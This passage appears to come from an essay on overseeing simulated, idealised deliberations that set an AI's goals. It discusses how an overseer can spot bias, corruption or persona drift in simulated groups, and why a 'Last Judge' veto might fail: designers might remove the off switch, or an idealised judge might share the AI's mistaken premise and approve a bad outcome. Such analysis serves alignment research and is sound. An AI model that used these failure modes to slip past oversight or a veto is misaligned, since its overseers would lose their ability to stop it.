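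Agreement among the runs can be evidence of a shared bias. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a bias that makes every run condemn schools, and a 50% chance that every run would condemn them without that bias. If every run does condemn schools, the chance of bias rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. The overseer would learn more from runs that use different models, starting groups and wordings of the question.

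Disagreement doesn't prove that a deliberation has gone wrong. Yudkowsky expects some of humanity's future wishes to depend on choices people haven't made yet, and he wants the AI to leave those choices open. He also accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different results, each acceptable by its own standards.

### Whether the group can still change its mind

Openness to correction may be the easiest sign to check at year 100, because it concerns what the group is doing now. The overseer can see whether critics of the verdict are still heard, whether anyone has edited their memories, and whether people can leave a faction without penalty. She could also copy the group and give the copy a strong argument that the original missed. If the copy can't state the argument fairly, something has probably gone wrong, whether or not the verdict about schools is right.

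A sound deliberation might fail this test, because some conclusions are worth making permanent. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity would choose a bill of rights that no later generation could repeal. A corrupted group could also pass by keeping up the appearance of debate. Still, the overseer can apply the test without knowing the right answer to the moral question. If a group has silenced its critics, she can use the test to stop it before their arguments disappear.

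Groups can also drift unintentionally. If language models play the simulated people, their assigned traits may fade, as in *Stable Personas*, and by year 100 the group might no longer represent the people it started with.

The people inside a simulated deliberation might notice a problem too late, after it had changed their own judgement. This could happen even if they can foresee any problem that we can, and even if they isolate part of the group and watch it from outside for signs of corruption. It is also easier for us to understand the pressures on us now than those on simulated people centuries into a deliberation, which is a reason to work on these problems before starting one.

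A clean inspection at year 100 would still be weak evidence about the next 400 years, just as 20 clean steps in the fatal-error model are weak evidence about the next 80.

### Why a judge doesn't settle what to aim for

The kind of deliberation chosen may also determine the answer. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, that they may lead to different values, and that none need be uniquely correct. A person who lets her idealised self decide has already chosen a kind of idealisation. She can still treat such selves as advisers and compare what they say, but she remains responsible for how much weight she gives them.

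*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues against relying on a judge to reject a bad result, and considers a version in which the judge is also idealised. Adding a judge may therefore not make the choice less urgent. The off switch might not work, or reckless designers who are sure of their goal might remove it. Even careful designers might disable it if it kept stopping the AI and they feared that a rival was about to launch something worse. A judge who vetoed every shocking conclusion in the earlier example would reject 66 out of 100 deliberations, so designers could easily conclude that she was faulty.

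A working switch could also fail if the idealised judge and the AI's goal rest on the same mistake. Suppose the procedure misunderstands what a human mind is, and the judge it produces realises that it isn't based on a real human. The judge might feel it has no right to interfere with a human project, and so approve an outcome the original person would have hated. The original person can't step in because he doesn't understand the mistake.

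Requiring the judge to approve of the procedure that created it doesn't solve this. The requirement favours judges that approve because the procedure produced them, and it excludes judges that see the procedure's flaws. If the AI's goal depends on the same procedure, the excluded judges are the ones most likely to object to the goal.

A judge can also make a bad goal more likely to succeed. Suppose half of all attempts fail because of technical errors, and one goal in five is terrible. Without a judge, designers achieve a terrible goal 10% of the time. If a judge catches every technical error but can't recognise a terrible goal, the designers can fix the errors and try again until the AI works, which raises the figure to 20%. But the judge also prevents every technical failure, some of which might have been just as bad. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* compares the judge to a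 seat belt, which is worth having unless it convinces the driver that crashes are harmless.
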